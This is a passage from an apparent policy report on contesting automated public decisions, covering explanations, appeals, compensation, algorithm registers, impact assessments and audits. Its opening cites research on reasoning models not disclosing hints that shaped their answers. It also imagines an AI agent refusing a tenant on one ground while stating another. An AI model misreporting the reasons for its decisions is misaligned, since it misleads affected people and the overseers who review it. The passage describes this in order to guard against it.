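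Models that reason at length before answering had a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these rates do not apply to current systems. An authority would still need its own evidence that a model's account is accurate before presenting it as the reason for a decision.

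In a housing office, the hint might be a remark in the file such as "probably still working". An AI agent could refuse Elena because of that remark but write that the tax register showed her income was too high. She would send a payslip to correct the register's figure and never learn of the remark.

If a fixed rule made the decision, the office can derive the reasons from the rule instead:

1. The program records each condition it tested, with the value, its source and date, and the result.
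2. A template that lawyers have approved turns each failed condition into a sentence.
3. The program changes the value that failed, runs all the rules again, and reports what Elena would then receive.
4. A language model may translate or simplify the text.
5. Software checks that every amount and date is still there, and a person checks the meaning.

The third step prevents mistakes like the one in Fettke and colleagues' example, where the explanation given to a supplier included a promised score that its own weights could not produce. The fifth step needs a person because software that only compares numbers would not detect that the word "not" had been left out.

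Reasons derived this way accurately describe what the program did, though the program may have misapplied the law. This helps Elena because, if the program used a figure from February, the letter will include that date, whereas a model asked to write a convincing letter might omit it.

The method does not work for a judgement about hardship, where the caseworker has to write down her own reasons. It also does not work for a learned score, which has no written conditions to report. The office could avoid this problem by using the score only to choose which files to investigate. It would then refuse an application only because of facts it had established, and those facts would be the reasons.

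### Fraud, secrecy and overload

Agencies worry that people who know how a system selects cases will change their behaviour to avoid selection. The law makes some allowance for this. French authorities need not disclose an algorithm if doing so would hinder the detection or prevention of offences. The GDPR lets states restrict the right of access by law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights.

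The concern is reasonable for selection criteria. If tenants knew that the city investigated only people with two employers, some would report only one. It is a weak objection to the letter to Elena, because the published regulation already states the income limit, and she could cheat only by giving false information. A sensible compromise is to keep exact weights and thresholds confidential but disclose the facts in a person's case before refusing or stopping a payment. If the city has only the score to disclose, it has a reason to investigate Elena but not to refuse her the payment.

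Secrecy is also a weaker argument against sending an individual letter than against publishing the whole system. The Court of Justice has held that a regulator or court must weigh trade secrets case by case, so it rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data to protect such secrets. Data about other people, such as the comparison scores that the Austrian expert wanted, must be weighed in the same way. A letter like Elena's would rarely need this procedure, since her income and the age of a register entry are not trade secrets.

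Applicants may find a long letter overwhelming and give up on it. HMRC's 14-page questionnaire about Child Benefit is a warning. The city could put the four points on the first page and offer the full rules and the case record separately, for advisers who want them.

Explaining decisions can also affect agencies. One expert in Schmude and colleagues' study predicted that institutions that explained their decisions properly "will be submerged by requests and contestation". Another argued that people need to be able to recognise an acceptable decision, so that they don't object merely to delay it. Both effects are plausible, but the study didn't measure them. A tenant who really earns 2,100 euros can see from the better letter that an objection about her income would fail. The typical letter doesn't show her this, so she may object anyway.

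If objections rise, the city should read them before it shortens the letters. If three hundred tenants replied that their jobs had ended, the caseworkers would have a lot of work, but the city would also have strong evidence that the tax register is out of date. It could then correct the other refusals based on the register without waiting for those tenants to write.

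## Disputing a decision and repairing the harm

Suppose Elena's letter shows that the city used an income of 2,100 euros from February, which she knows is out of date. She has to get the record corrected, have the refusal reconsidered and recover the allowance she has missed. If the housing office will not change its decision, she can go to a tribunal and then perhaps to a court. Even if she wins at one of these steps, the city may not change its program, which would then refuse the next tenant who has lost a job.

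### From noticing the error to a hearing

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's December 2025 report on job seekers shows how people can miss their chance to object. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, software that had not been updated to match the law unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. The template for cancellation letters at Services Australia, which pays benefits, gave as its only reason that the person had no reasonable excuse for failing to meet a requirement. It put information about review in small print at the end. The agency called the letter a notice of a decision under social security law, but the Ombudsman doubted that many recipients would realise this meant they could go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Officials also explain penalties by telephone. In one of four recordings that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the official did not mention the right to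 review, though four recordings are too few to show how often this happens.

Correcting the data is a separate task, because the tax office keeps the record and the housing office made the decision. If the tax office corrects Elena's income in July, her refusal from June still stands until the housing office learns of the correction and runs her case again. She could easily think she had solved the problem. The Ombudsman favours a "no wrong door" approach, in which people don't need to know which body handles their complaint. Services Australia did the opposite with complaints about employment services providers, the contractors that set job seekers' tasks. Its template reply thanked people for their feedback and suggested they contact the relevant organisation. Under a "no wrong door" approach, Elena's housing office could accept her payslip, correct its own file and send the evidence to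 the tax office.

Internal reconsideration comes next, but it may not cover the step that caused the harm. Services Australia doesn't review the demerits that providers record for missed tasks, and sends people who dispute them back to the provider or to the employment department, DEWR. A job seeker also cannot appeal against the agency's assessment of whether she can meet her requirements. She can therefore reach the Penalty Zone, where she risks losing money, through steps that nobody outside the process has reviewed. Official information about appeals is also contradictory. DEWR told the Ombudsman that job plans inform people of their right to appeal against provider decisions that affect their payments, while other material suggested that many provider decisions were not open to appeal.

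*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam makes parking fines easier to dispute. Camera cars read licence plates and check them against a parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, a human reviewer checks four photographs for exceptional circumstances, such as unloading. A driver who is fined can see photographs of the car and its surroundings on a website and has six weeks to object, so she can argue about the same evidence the reviewer used. Elena would need to see the register entry, and the official reconsidering her case would need to see her payslip, because the original screen will still show 2,100 euros.

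A tribunal can look at the facts independently, but reaching one takes time and persistence. Civil servants in Amsterdam told Alfrink and colleagues that the existing procedures could be costly and stressful, relied heavily on paper mail and made people feel like offenders. The city's legal department phones people who have appealed, looks for another solution and offers them the chance to withdraw their appeal. Such a call might get Elena her money within days, but if she withdrew, the tribunal would never rule on whether the city may rely on old register entries.

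### In court

Courts are slower and more expensive, and they usually ask whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. In November 2026, an Australian court recognised a risk that a person's informal care would break down but found no arguable basis for restoring their disability support funding, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses application to restore disability support funding* (2026).

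Software is also hard to challenge in court. In Jin and Salehi's *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), 17 people who work in or with American public defenders' offices described trying to question software that produces criminal evidence, such as facial recognition and DNA analysis programs. They struggled to find out how companies had developed and tested the software, and how the authorities used it. Judges and jurors tended to accept the results uncritically. Experts who could explain the flaws were scarce, and defence offices had little money to pay them. A person disputing a benefit decision would probably face similar problems, and may have no lawyer.

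Several of those interviewed also said that prosecutors and software companies had withdrawn evidence after a judge allowed the defence to examine the program closely. The defendant benefits, but the program goes unexamined and the authorities can use it against someone else. A housing office could do the same by agreeing, on the morning of Elena's hearing, to pay her the 125 euros a month. To prevent this, a legislature could let the tribunal continue reviewing the program after the office settles the claim. At the least, the office should have to record the settlement as a decision it changed.

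### Payments that stop during the challenge

Elena has to pay her rent during this process. If it takes six months, she will be 750 euros short, and she may give up or accept a poor settlement because she needs the money.

Someone who loses an existing income is under greater pressure. When a job seeker in Australia's Penalty Zone misses a task, the system suspends her payment immediately. People in the earlier zones first have five business days to give a valid reason or reconnect with their provider. The Ombudsman found the immediate suspensions unfair, because financial pressure makes it harder for people to challenge a penalty.

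Services Australia's reviews suggest how often such suspensions were unjustified. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27 per cent of them, about 4,900, after talking to the job seekers. In 21 per cent of the rejected cases from July 2022 onwards, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another 21 per cent, the person had confused the requirement with a similar one or turned up at the wrong time or place. In 7 per cent, there had been no failure.

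Suspension serves a purpose because it prompts people to get in touch. In 2023–24, providers suspended the payments of 734,220 people, of whom only 6,895 received a financial penalty. A warning with a five-day deadline also prompts people to get in touch, and the Ombudsman recommended giving everyone those five days. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying the decision belonged to DEWR.

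A fair general rule would be to keep paying an existing benefit until the first review is decided, unless the agency has strong evidence of fraud. New applicants like Elena have no payment to continue, but the city could start a provisional payment when she sends evidence that contradicts the register, and ask for the money back if she loses. The city would not recover all of these payments, but it would no longer gain from a slow review.

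### Disability plans that a tribunal cannot change

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). In late 2025, Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing at the agency that runs the scheme about a new planning model, under which a computer program would generate participants' plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them.

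The tribunal's role would also shrink. At present it can alter a plan or restore funding. Under the new model it could only send a plan back for another assessment, according to legal advice to the agency reported by Guardian Australia. *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) reported that executives had confirmed the change at a Senate hearing. Most participants would no longer be able to appeal to any outside body against their total funding. In a joint statement published by People with Disability Australia, *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, the organisations objected that the new review routes also appeared to narrow the grounds for a challenge.

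A participant loses more protection when the error is in the program than when it is in the assessment. Suppose an assessor records that a man can shower alone when he can't, and the program sets his budget at A$40,000 a year. If the tribunal sends the case back, a new assessor can correct the answer and the program will calculate a higher budget. But if the assessor recorded everything correctly and the program gives too little weight to help at night, a second assessment will again produce A$40,000, and the tribunal will have no way to raise it even if it is convinced that he needs A$55,000.

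The agency could reasonably reply that people with similar needs should receive similar budgets, and that setting amounts case by case at a tribunal favours those who appeal. The government also wants to slow the growth of the scheme's costs. But a formula can be consistent and still set everyone's budget too low. The Parliamentary Library's digest quotes the researcher Georgia van Toorn as arguing that if algorithms determine who gets support, their modelling, classification rules and training data must be open to scrutiny. If the tribunal can't change a plan, it should at least be able to rule that the formula is wrong and require the agency to correct it.

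Parliament passed a new law on the scheme on 19 August 2026. It allows the agency to automate specific administrative actions, including claims and payments, and supports the introduction of the new plans from 1 April 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). SBS News' *Controversial NDIS changes get last-minute green light as Labor cuts deal* (2026) reported that the government made 63 changes to the bill hours before the final vote. The 2025 briefing is therefore not a reliable guide to the powers the tribunal will have. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) described an independent review that must consider the effect on appeal rights and is due to begin in October 2027, six months after the new plans start.

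Participants can also ask for a new assessment before the scheduled date, but since August they have needed a significant and ongoing change in their circumstances. This route therefore doesn't help someone whose plan was wrong from the start. According to NDIS (2026), the agency has 90 days just to decide whether to reassess a participant, although participants can still request urgent changes to a plan.

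### Who contests, what and when

Developers, officials who use a system, the people it affects and their representatives can all contest it, according to Jin and Salehi's summary of earlier research. They may object to a single output, a decision based on it or the system as a whole, either during development, before a decision takes effect or afterwards. The information they need depends on who is objecting, to what and when. An official who doubts a risk score could use a measure of the model's confidence, while Elena's lawyer would also want to know how the office used the score.

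In 2019 the Australian government proposed that people should be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm that affects them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined what organisations and individuals expected from this right. Of the 116 published responses to the proposal, 65 discussed it. Many wanted the right to cover more, including a system's design, its training data and its effects on groups. Some asked for class actions, because an algorithm often affects people as members of a group and few individuals can afford to sue. Others wanted lawyers, community groups or the government to be able to act for those affected. Victoria's information commissioner wanted the right to extend to people an algorithm might affect in the future.

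Most responses came from universities and businesses, so they are weak evidence of what benefit recipients want. But the case for collective challenges is strong when the fault is in a general rule. Elena can't show from one file that the tax register is often out of date, but a tenants' association could collect 50 refusals and compare them. The association might also be able to challenge the program before the city started using it, when a change would cost less and nobody had lost money.

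One submission, from a forum at the consulting firm KPMG, argued that victims should not be the only ones responsible for contesting decisions. That is a good reason to require agencies to look for errors themselves, but individual challenges are still necessary because some errors don't show up in an agency's records.

### Five contestability loops

Alfrink and colleagues' model shows how a dispute could reach the people who write the software and set the policy. It starts with the way a city normally works, in which citizens elect a council, the council makes policy, developers turn the policy into software, and the software helps to make decisions about citizens. Five loops let objections go back through these steps.

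| Loop | Route | Example in Elena's city |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | From a citizen to an individual decision | Elena asks for her refusal to be reconsidered |
| **2** | From citizens to software development | Tenants test the application form and tell the developers that it has no field for a job that has ended |
| **3** | From citizens to policy | A tenants' association asks the council to define "income" as current earnings |
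| **4** | From all disputes together to software development | The office finds that 40 successful objections involved old register entries, and changes the income check |
| **5** | From all disputes together to policy | Repeated hardship claims lead the council to reconsider the income limit |

Loops 4 and 5 need someone to collect the results of individual disputes and look for patterns. Without these loops, Elena's success would change only her own case. In Australia, for example, tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but the government kept using it.

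The researchers based the model on interviews with 17 civil servants in Amsterdam. They first showed each person a two-minute film about an imaginary camera car that detects rubbish in the streets. In the film, residents complain about problems such as false detections, discuss them with the city and get the system changed. The researchers then identified 13 obstacles to making this work in practice, concerning citizens' participation, democratic control and the city's capacity.

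Amsterdam concentrated on loops 1 and 2. Staff who checked the results of certain systems could report faults through software they shared with developers, but citizens could not report faults there directly. The city had no process for using citizens' feedback to retrain machine-learning models. After council elections, it updated its policies but did not routinely update the software that applied them. Contracts with suppliers typically lasted three years, and if the city realized partway through that it should have asked for more transparency, it sometimes had to wait for the next tender.

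The interviewees also worried about "reporting inequality". Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often than others, and get better service as a result. If the housing office fixed only the faults that people complained about, it would mostly help tenants who are good at complaining. Some civil servants replied that a single complaint can still justify a change that benefits most people. For example, correcting the income check in response to Elena's complaint would also help tenants who never wrote to the office.

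Staff time may be the hardest problem. One civil servant compared disputes about algorithms with freedom of information requests, which the city was answering two years late. Another thought the city was too quick to treat people who complain as difficult, and said of ten similar complaints: "There might be something wrong so let us look at that."

All 17 interviewees worked for one city, ten of them in innovation and research, and the researchers found some of them through colleagues' recommendations. The interviewees know the obstacles inside the organisation well, but the researchers did not ask residents what had stopped them from objecting. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that a fully contestable system needs all five loops, but they have not tested whether a city with all five makes fewer mistakes.

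### Why few appeals do not prove accuracy

Agencies sometimes defend a system by pointing out that few people appeal. Suppose Elena's city refuses 10,000 applications in a year, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Tenants appeal against 5 per cent of the wrong refusals and win 60 per cent of those appeals. The number of corrections is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30.

The other 970 wrong refusals stand. The city could truthfully report that only 0.3 per cent of its refusals were overturned on appeal, although 10 per cent were wrong.

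Most wrong refusals stand because the people affected don't appeal, not because the tribunal makes mistakes. If the tribunal corrected every wrong refusal that reached it, the number corrected would rise only from 30 to 50. If the share of people appealing rose from 5 to 20 per cent and the tribunal corrected the same share of the wrong refusals it heard, the number would rise to 120. A fall in appeals may mean that the program has improved, or that the office has moved the information about appeals to the back of the letter.

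Services Australia's 27 per cent is more useful evidence, because its officials investigated the alleged failures without waiting for job seekers to appeal. However, it covers only people in the Penalty Zone. DEWR checked earlier stages and removed between 17 and 19 per cent of the failures that providers had recorded. The Ombudsman also reported that Services Australia found 51 per cent of the people it assessed between July and September 2024 incapable of meeting the requirements in their job plans. This figure shows how much officials can learn by talking to people, but it is not an overturn rate, because the assessment does not review a particular provider decision, and in 60 per cent of these cases the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed.

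DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, so it could not have calculated an appeal rate. It also could not say what had happened to complaints about providers. From July 2022 to July 2024, job seekers made 11,652 complaints, 94 per cent of them about providers. DEWR began recording complaint outcomes only in March 2025.

It was also unclear how DEWR used the overturn rates it did have. Over the same two years, it issued 11 warning notices and one performance improvement plan for Workforce Australia, which has 41 providers. It also asked 29 providers to explain inappropriate use of the framework, but only in the last three months of the period. The data for Alfrink and colleagues' fourth loop existed, but providers faced few consequences until late in the period.

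An office can estimate its error rate by reopening a random sample of refusals and contacting the applicants. If 10 per cent of refusals were wrong, a sample of 200 would include about 20 wrong refusals, some of which the applicants had never thought to question.

### Compensation for the cancelled payments

When an agency discovers an error that affects many people, it has to decide whether to repair the harm without being asked or wait for the people affected to request it. DEWR did some of both for the 964 people affected by the unlawful cancellations.

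DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had done what the law required and considered their circumstances. It reviewed its computer records and recommended compensation for 603 people without asking them for anything. It invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 replied, and 37 of them succeeded. DEWR then found evidence in its own records for 11 more. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445, or roughly four weeks' benefit.

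The Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable, mainly because people had to produce old evidence to fix the agencies' mistake, in some cases more than three years after the cancellation. DEWR paused the cancellations in July 2024 but did not write to those affected until June 2025, and its first letter left out the date of the cancellation and the reasons for it. People would have had to work out which missed appointment DEWR meant and then prove why they had missed it.

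The Ombudsman also objected that DEWR required people who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation to claim those losses separately. By 1 December, nobody had done so. Very probably some of the 964 had such costs, since they lived on payments below the poverty line. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to invite people to describe all their losses, including stress, before it decided how much to pay. The letter confirming compensation left out the amount, so recipients couldn't use it to judge whether to claim more.

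DEWR argued in its defence that the government's compensation scheme requires it to establish each person's actual loss. Some of the 964 would probably have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. The Ombudsman replied that this possibility did not make the cancellations lawful or reduce their immediate effect on people's ability to buy necessities.

The Ombudsman has the better argument. The agencies never gave an official the chance to decide, so nobody can know what an official would have decided, and the agencies should bear the cost of that uncertainty. Paying the remaining 313 people the average amount DEWR recommended for the others would have cost about A$450,000, which is small compared with the roughly A$1.256 billion DEWR spent on Workforce Australia in 2024–25.

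The response rate also shows how much depends on whether the agency or the citizen has to act. Of the 361 people DEWR asked for information, 85 per cent did not reply. About two thirds of those who replied succeeded, but they may have had stronger cases, so the rest might not have succeeded as often. Still, some who did not reply had surely moved, no longer had any documents or did not understand the letter.

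### Correcting every similar case

Elena's city could avoid this by treating a successful challenge as a reason to search for similar cases. The procedure might look like this:

1. The official who overturns a refusal records the cause, such as an income figure more than three months old.
2. The office searches its event log for every refusal with the same cause.
3. It checks whatever it can from its own records and starts paying where the available evidence favours the tenant.
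4. It writes to everyone affected, explains the error and states how much it will pay.
5. It corrects the program, then runs the old cases again to confirm that the error has gone.

Suppose outdated income figures caused 700 of the city's 1,000 wrong refusals. The search finds these 700, along with 200 correct refusals that were also based on outdated figures.

| | Individual appeals | Correction of similar cases |
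|---|---|---|
| **Wrong refusals corrected** | 30 | 700 |
| **Wrong refusals left** | 970 | 300 |
| **Who has to act first** | Each tenant | The office, after one successful challenge |
| **Main weakness** | Most people never appeal | Misses errors with other causes, and may pay some people who do not qualify |

If the city paid all 900 tenants 125 euros a month while it spent two months checking, the 200 who did not qualify would cost it 50,000 euros. The other 700 would receive 87,500 euros a month that the city already owed them.

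The city should be more careful when a search finds people it has overpaid. Tenants rarely object if the office corrects a refusal without asking them, but someone who faces a demand for repayment needs a chance to respond first. The office should therefore automate group corrections only when they favour the applicants. It must also keep individual appeals open for the 300 errors with other causes and for people who believe the group correction was wrong in their case.

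The Robodebt refunds show that an agency can repay hundreds of thousands of people, but they began only after the government had conceded a test case. An agency that recorded why each challenge succeeded could start repaying people after the first few successful challenges.

### Objections drafted by AI

Language models could change the number of people who appeal. A tenant can now describe her problem in her own language and have a chatbot draft a formal objection within minutes. This could reduce the reporting inequality that worried Amsterdam's civil servants, because people who write poorly or can't afford a lawyer could produce a competent letter.

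It could also lengthen the tribunal's waiting list. Suppose that tenants now appeal against 5 per cent of the 1,000 wrong refusals and 1 per cent of the 9,000 correct ones, or 140 refusals a year. If drafting tools quadrupled both rates, there would be 560 appeals. At the same success rate, the tribunal would eventually correct 120 wrong refusals instead of 30. But if it can hear only 200 cases a year, the queue would grow by 360 people each year, and Elena would wait much longer for her money. One 2019 response that Lyons and colleagues analysed raised the concern that a "flurry of objections" might block decision-making and prolong people's hardship.

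Some AI-drafted objections will also be long, leave out the decisive fact or cite a law that does not exist, and an official has to read them all. A ban would be hard to enforce and would mainly hurt people without other help. The city could instead make the letter unnecessary in simple cases by offering a form that shows Elena the February figure, asks whether her income has changed since then and lets her upload a payslip. This would give the caseworker everything he needs, whether or not she had help filling it in.

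## Public registers, impact assessments and outside audits

Elena can dispute a refusal only after she receives it, and she may never learn that a risk score also held up her payment. Public registers, impact assessments and outside audits are meant to expose faulty systems without waiting for a complaint. In a register, an authority describes each system it uses. Before using a system, the authority writes an impact assessment, mainly for its own managers and for regulators, estimating the harm the system could do. In an audit, an outside body tests a system against set criteria and reports its findings to a parliament or the public.

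### What three governments publish about their systems

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in November 2021, is a template in which a public body describes what a tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions about people. Few bodies used it at first. Ministers later made publication compulsory for central departments, and the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. Even then, an official responsible for the standard told the Open Government Partnership for its *United Kingdom digital governance story* that when teams agreed in a meeting, it did not mean they would submit their records at once.

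By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool covered by the rules that departments had identified by March of that year, and it met that deadline. The promise did not cover public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had failed to identify. Other public bodies, such as city councils, are only encouraged to publish, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. If Elena's city were in England, its housing office would not have to publish anything. Bodies that publish may withhold details that could endanger safety, hinder law enforcement, harm a company's commercial interests or help people game the system.

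The Dutch register is much larger. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, of which 41 concerned high-risk AI systems and 653 "impactful" algorithms. Coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had 69 entries, while Maastricht had joined the register but published nothing. Only two of the 25 regional health services had any entries. A resident of Maastricht can't tell from the register whether the city uses no algorithms or has not described them.

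The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much a government has disclosed. Dutch customs selects shipments for inspection with thousands of risk profiles, hundreds of which concern military and other sensitive goods. The *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) from the national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, notes that customs presents those hundreds of profiles to the public as a single algorithm.

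Nobody knows how many systems are missing from the Dutch register. The campaign group Open State Foundation, in *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), estimated that governments had published only 2 per cent of their impactful algorithms after two years. The register has roughly doubled in size since, so if the estimate was right, the share is still small. Some of the most sensitive agencies have been slow. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in 2025 that the tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms. The service that pays childcare benefits, the subject of a national scandal, was not due to register its algorithms until 2026.

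Canada launched its first register of federal AI uses in November 2025, which the government described as an important step in building public trust (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Officials assembled this early version from existing documents, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, and about a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

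| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Canada (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Latest count** | 125 records, April 2026 | 1,450 descriptions, June 2026 | 409 systems, November 2025 |
| **Duty to publish** | Central departments and some attached bodies | None in law | A commitment in the government's AI strategy |
| **Main known gap** | City councils and other local bodies need not publish | Many public bodies have no entries | Most federal organisations do not appear |

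### Visibility without contestability

Das and colleagues conclude that Canada's register offers "visibility without contestability". Entries describe what a system can do and how much time it saves, but include little about how officials use its output, how staff learn to recognise its errors or how an affected person could object. One example is Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry barely explains how officers review the tool's matches, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag only advises an officer or automatically leads to a search.

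The researchers also looked for Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses in processing applications for visas and for study and work permits. They found no entry under that name, despite years of public concern about the tool. The department may have described it under another name, but an applicant who searched for "Chinook" would find nothing.

The government's own employees are the intended users of 86 per cent of the systems, and many of the systems, such as a tool for translating memos, need no appeal procedure. But employees can use some of them to decide something about a citizen. The register includes a system that helps officers assess applications for foreign workers, and another that identifies employment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. Das and colleagues studied the register's text, not the systems in use, so some agencies may have good procedures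 for objections that they left out of the register. A second version, which is to reflect users' comments, is due by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026).

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) offers four questions for judging such instruments: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A register entry for Elena's risk score might answer the first two by naming housing applicants and the risk of wrongly delayed payments. To help her, it would also have to name an office that accepts complaints about the score and can release the money. She would still need a letter from the city telling her that it had scored her.

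### Scoring a benefit system in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire. In its 2024 version, it had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning steps that reduce the risk. The scoring works as follows:

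1. Answers about risk earn points, for example if the clients are vulnerable, the stakes are high, the algorithm is hard to explain or the effects are hard to reverse. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score.
2. Answers about mitigation earn separate points, for example for consulting outsiders, testing the data for bias or providing a way to appeal.
3. If the agency has at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw score by 15 per cent. Otherwise the raw score stands.
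4. The result places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0–25% | Slight, brief and reversible | General explanation of common results |
| **II** | 26–50% | Moderate and probably reversible | Review by an outside expert; software may decide alone |
| **III** | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | Outside review; a person makes the final decision; the department's top official approves the system |
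| **IV** | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two outside reviews; a person makes the final decision; the Treasury Board approves the system |

Suppose a Canadian federal agency paid Elena's allowance and planned to use the risk score that her city uses. Its answers would earn many points, because applicants are poor, a delay can cost them their home and the model uses personal data from another agency. They would earn fewer where the agency can reverse a refusal. Say the raw score is 58 per cent, and the agency has 82 per cent of the mitigation points. The final score is

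0.85 × 58 = 49.3 per cent,

which puts the system at Level II. With 79 per cent of the mitigation points, there would be no reduction, and the system would be at Level III. A few answers about consultation or documentation can therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision on each application. This happens only near the boundaries. Between Levels II and III, it affects raw scores from just over 50 to about 59 per cent, because 50/0.85 is 58.8.

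Rewarding mitigation makes sense in principle, since an agency that tests its data for bias should do less harm than one that does not. But the agency answers the questions itself, and many of them are about whether a procedure exists, not how well it works. An agency could earn points for having an appeal process that 95 per cent of wrongly refused applicants never use. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) compared assessment tools and found that Canada's had only a few questions about contestability.

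Agencies must publish the completed assessment, which would let a tenants' association challenge the answers, but few are available. Das and colleagues cite a count by researchers at Western University in Ontario, who found published government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools. Many of those tools may not need one, because they make no decisions about people or are older than the directive. But the shortfall is hard to explain by exemptions alone, since Das and colleagues also found few completed assessments in the register. The directive is an internal government policy, so its enforcement depends largely on the Treasury Board and the agencies.

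### Impact assessments in the EU and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk AI systems. The authority must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the harm they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
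- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 uses no scores or levels, so a public authority can't reduce its duties by collecting points. But the article also doesn't specify how serious a risk must be before the public authority has to abandon the system. A recital suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but the article doesn't require consulting them.

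Article 27 has been postponed until 2 December 2027, as have the Act's oversight duties. The later deadline of August 2030 applies to the current version of the risk model that Elena's city already uses.

American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality and possible effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that fall short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

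That duty to stop is stronger than anything in Article 27. But Gaikwad and colleagues point out that the memorandum dropped two protections from its 2024 predecessor, notice to affected people and the chance to opt out. Compliance with federal AI rules has also been patchy, or at least hard to verify. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

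### The Netherlands Court of Audit tests algorithms

An authority that assesses its own system has an interest in a good result. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, is independent of the government and has tested public-sector algorithms against a published framework since 2021. The framework covers governance and accountability, the data and the model, privacy, and IT management. Its 2022 report *Algoritmes getoetst* tested nine algorithms and found that only three met all the basic requirements. The report's recommendations included checking continuously for bias during both design and use.

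In May 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reported on iTrechter, software that the Dutch police use to search sensor data for signs of crime. On motorways, cameras read the number plate of every passing car, and iTrechter compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car matches a profile, officers decide whether to follow it up. A match alone is not enough for them to use police powers.

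The auditors checked whether the police had controlled 48 risks, and found that they had controlled most of them well or in part. A public prosecutor must approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the auditors also found serious gaps:

- **Privacy assessment:** the law requires the police to assess the effects of such large-scale data processing on privacy. They had not done so.
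- **Need for the data:** for about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data they used.
- **Indirect discrimination:** the police had taken no measures against the risk that a seemingly neutral profile selects one group more often than others.
- **Results:** the police did not track what the matches led to, so nobody could determine how many were followed up or how many of those were useful.
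- **Ageing software:** the police had intended to replace iTrechter for five years, and could not fully demonstrate that its systems were secure.

The fourth gap makes the third harder to close. If the police don't record what happens after a match, they can't compare how often different groups of drivers are stopped needlessly. Drivers can't be relied on to supply the missing information either, since they may not know that a profile selected their cars.

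The audit of customs profiles found a similar problem. Customs carried out 500 more checks on sensitive goods in 2024 than it had agreed to, but it could not show that the profiles behind most of these checks worked. Several of the profiles the auditors examined had produced at most one match that year. Another was set up wrongly, so that all but one of its matches came from an incorrect profile. Customs had a procedure for evaluating profiles by what inspectors found, but in the evaluations the auditors saw, staff had mainly counted matches and checks.

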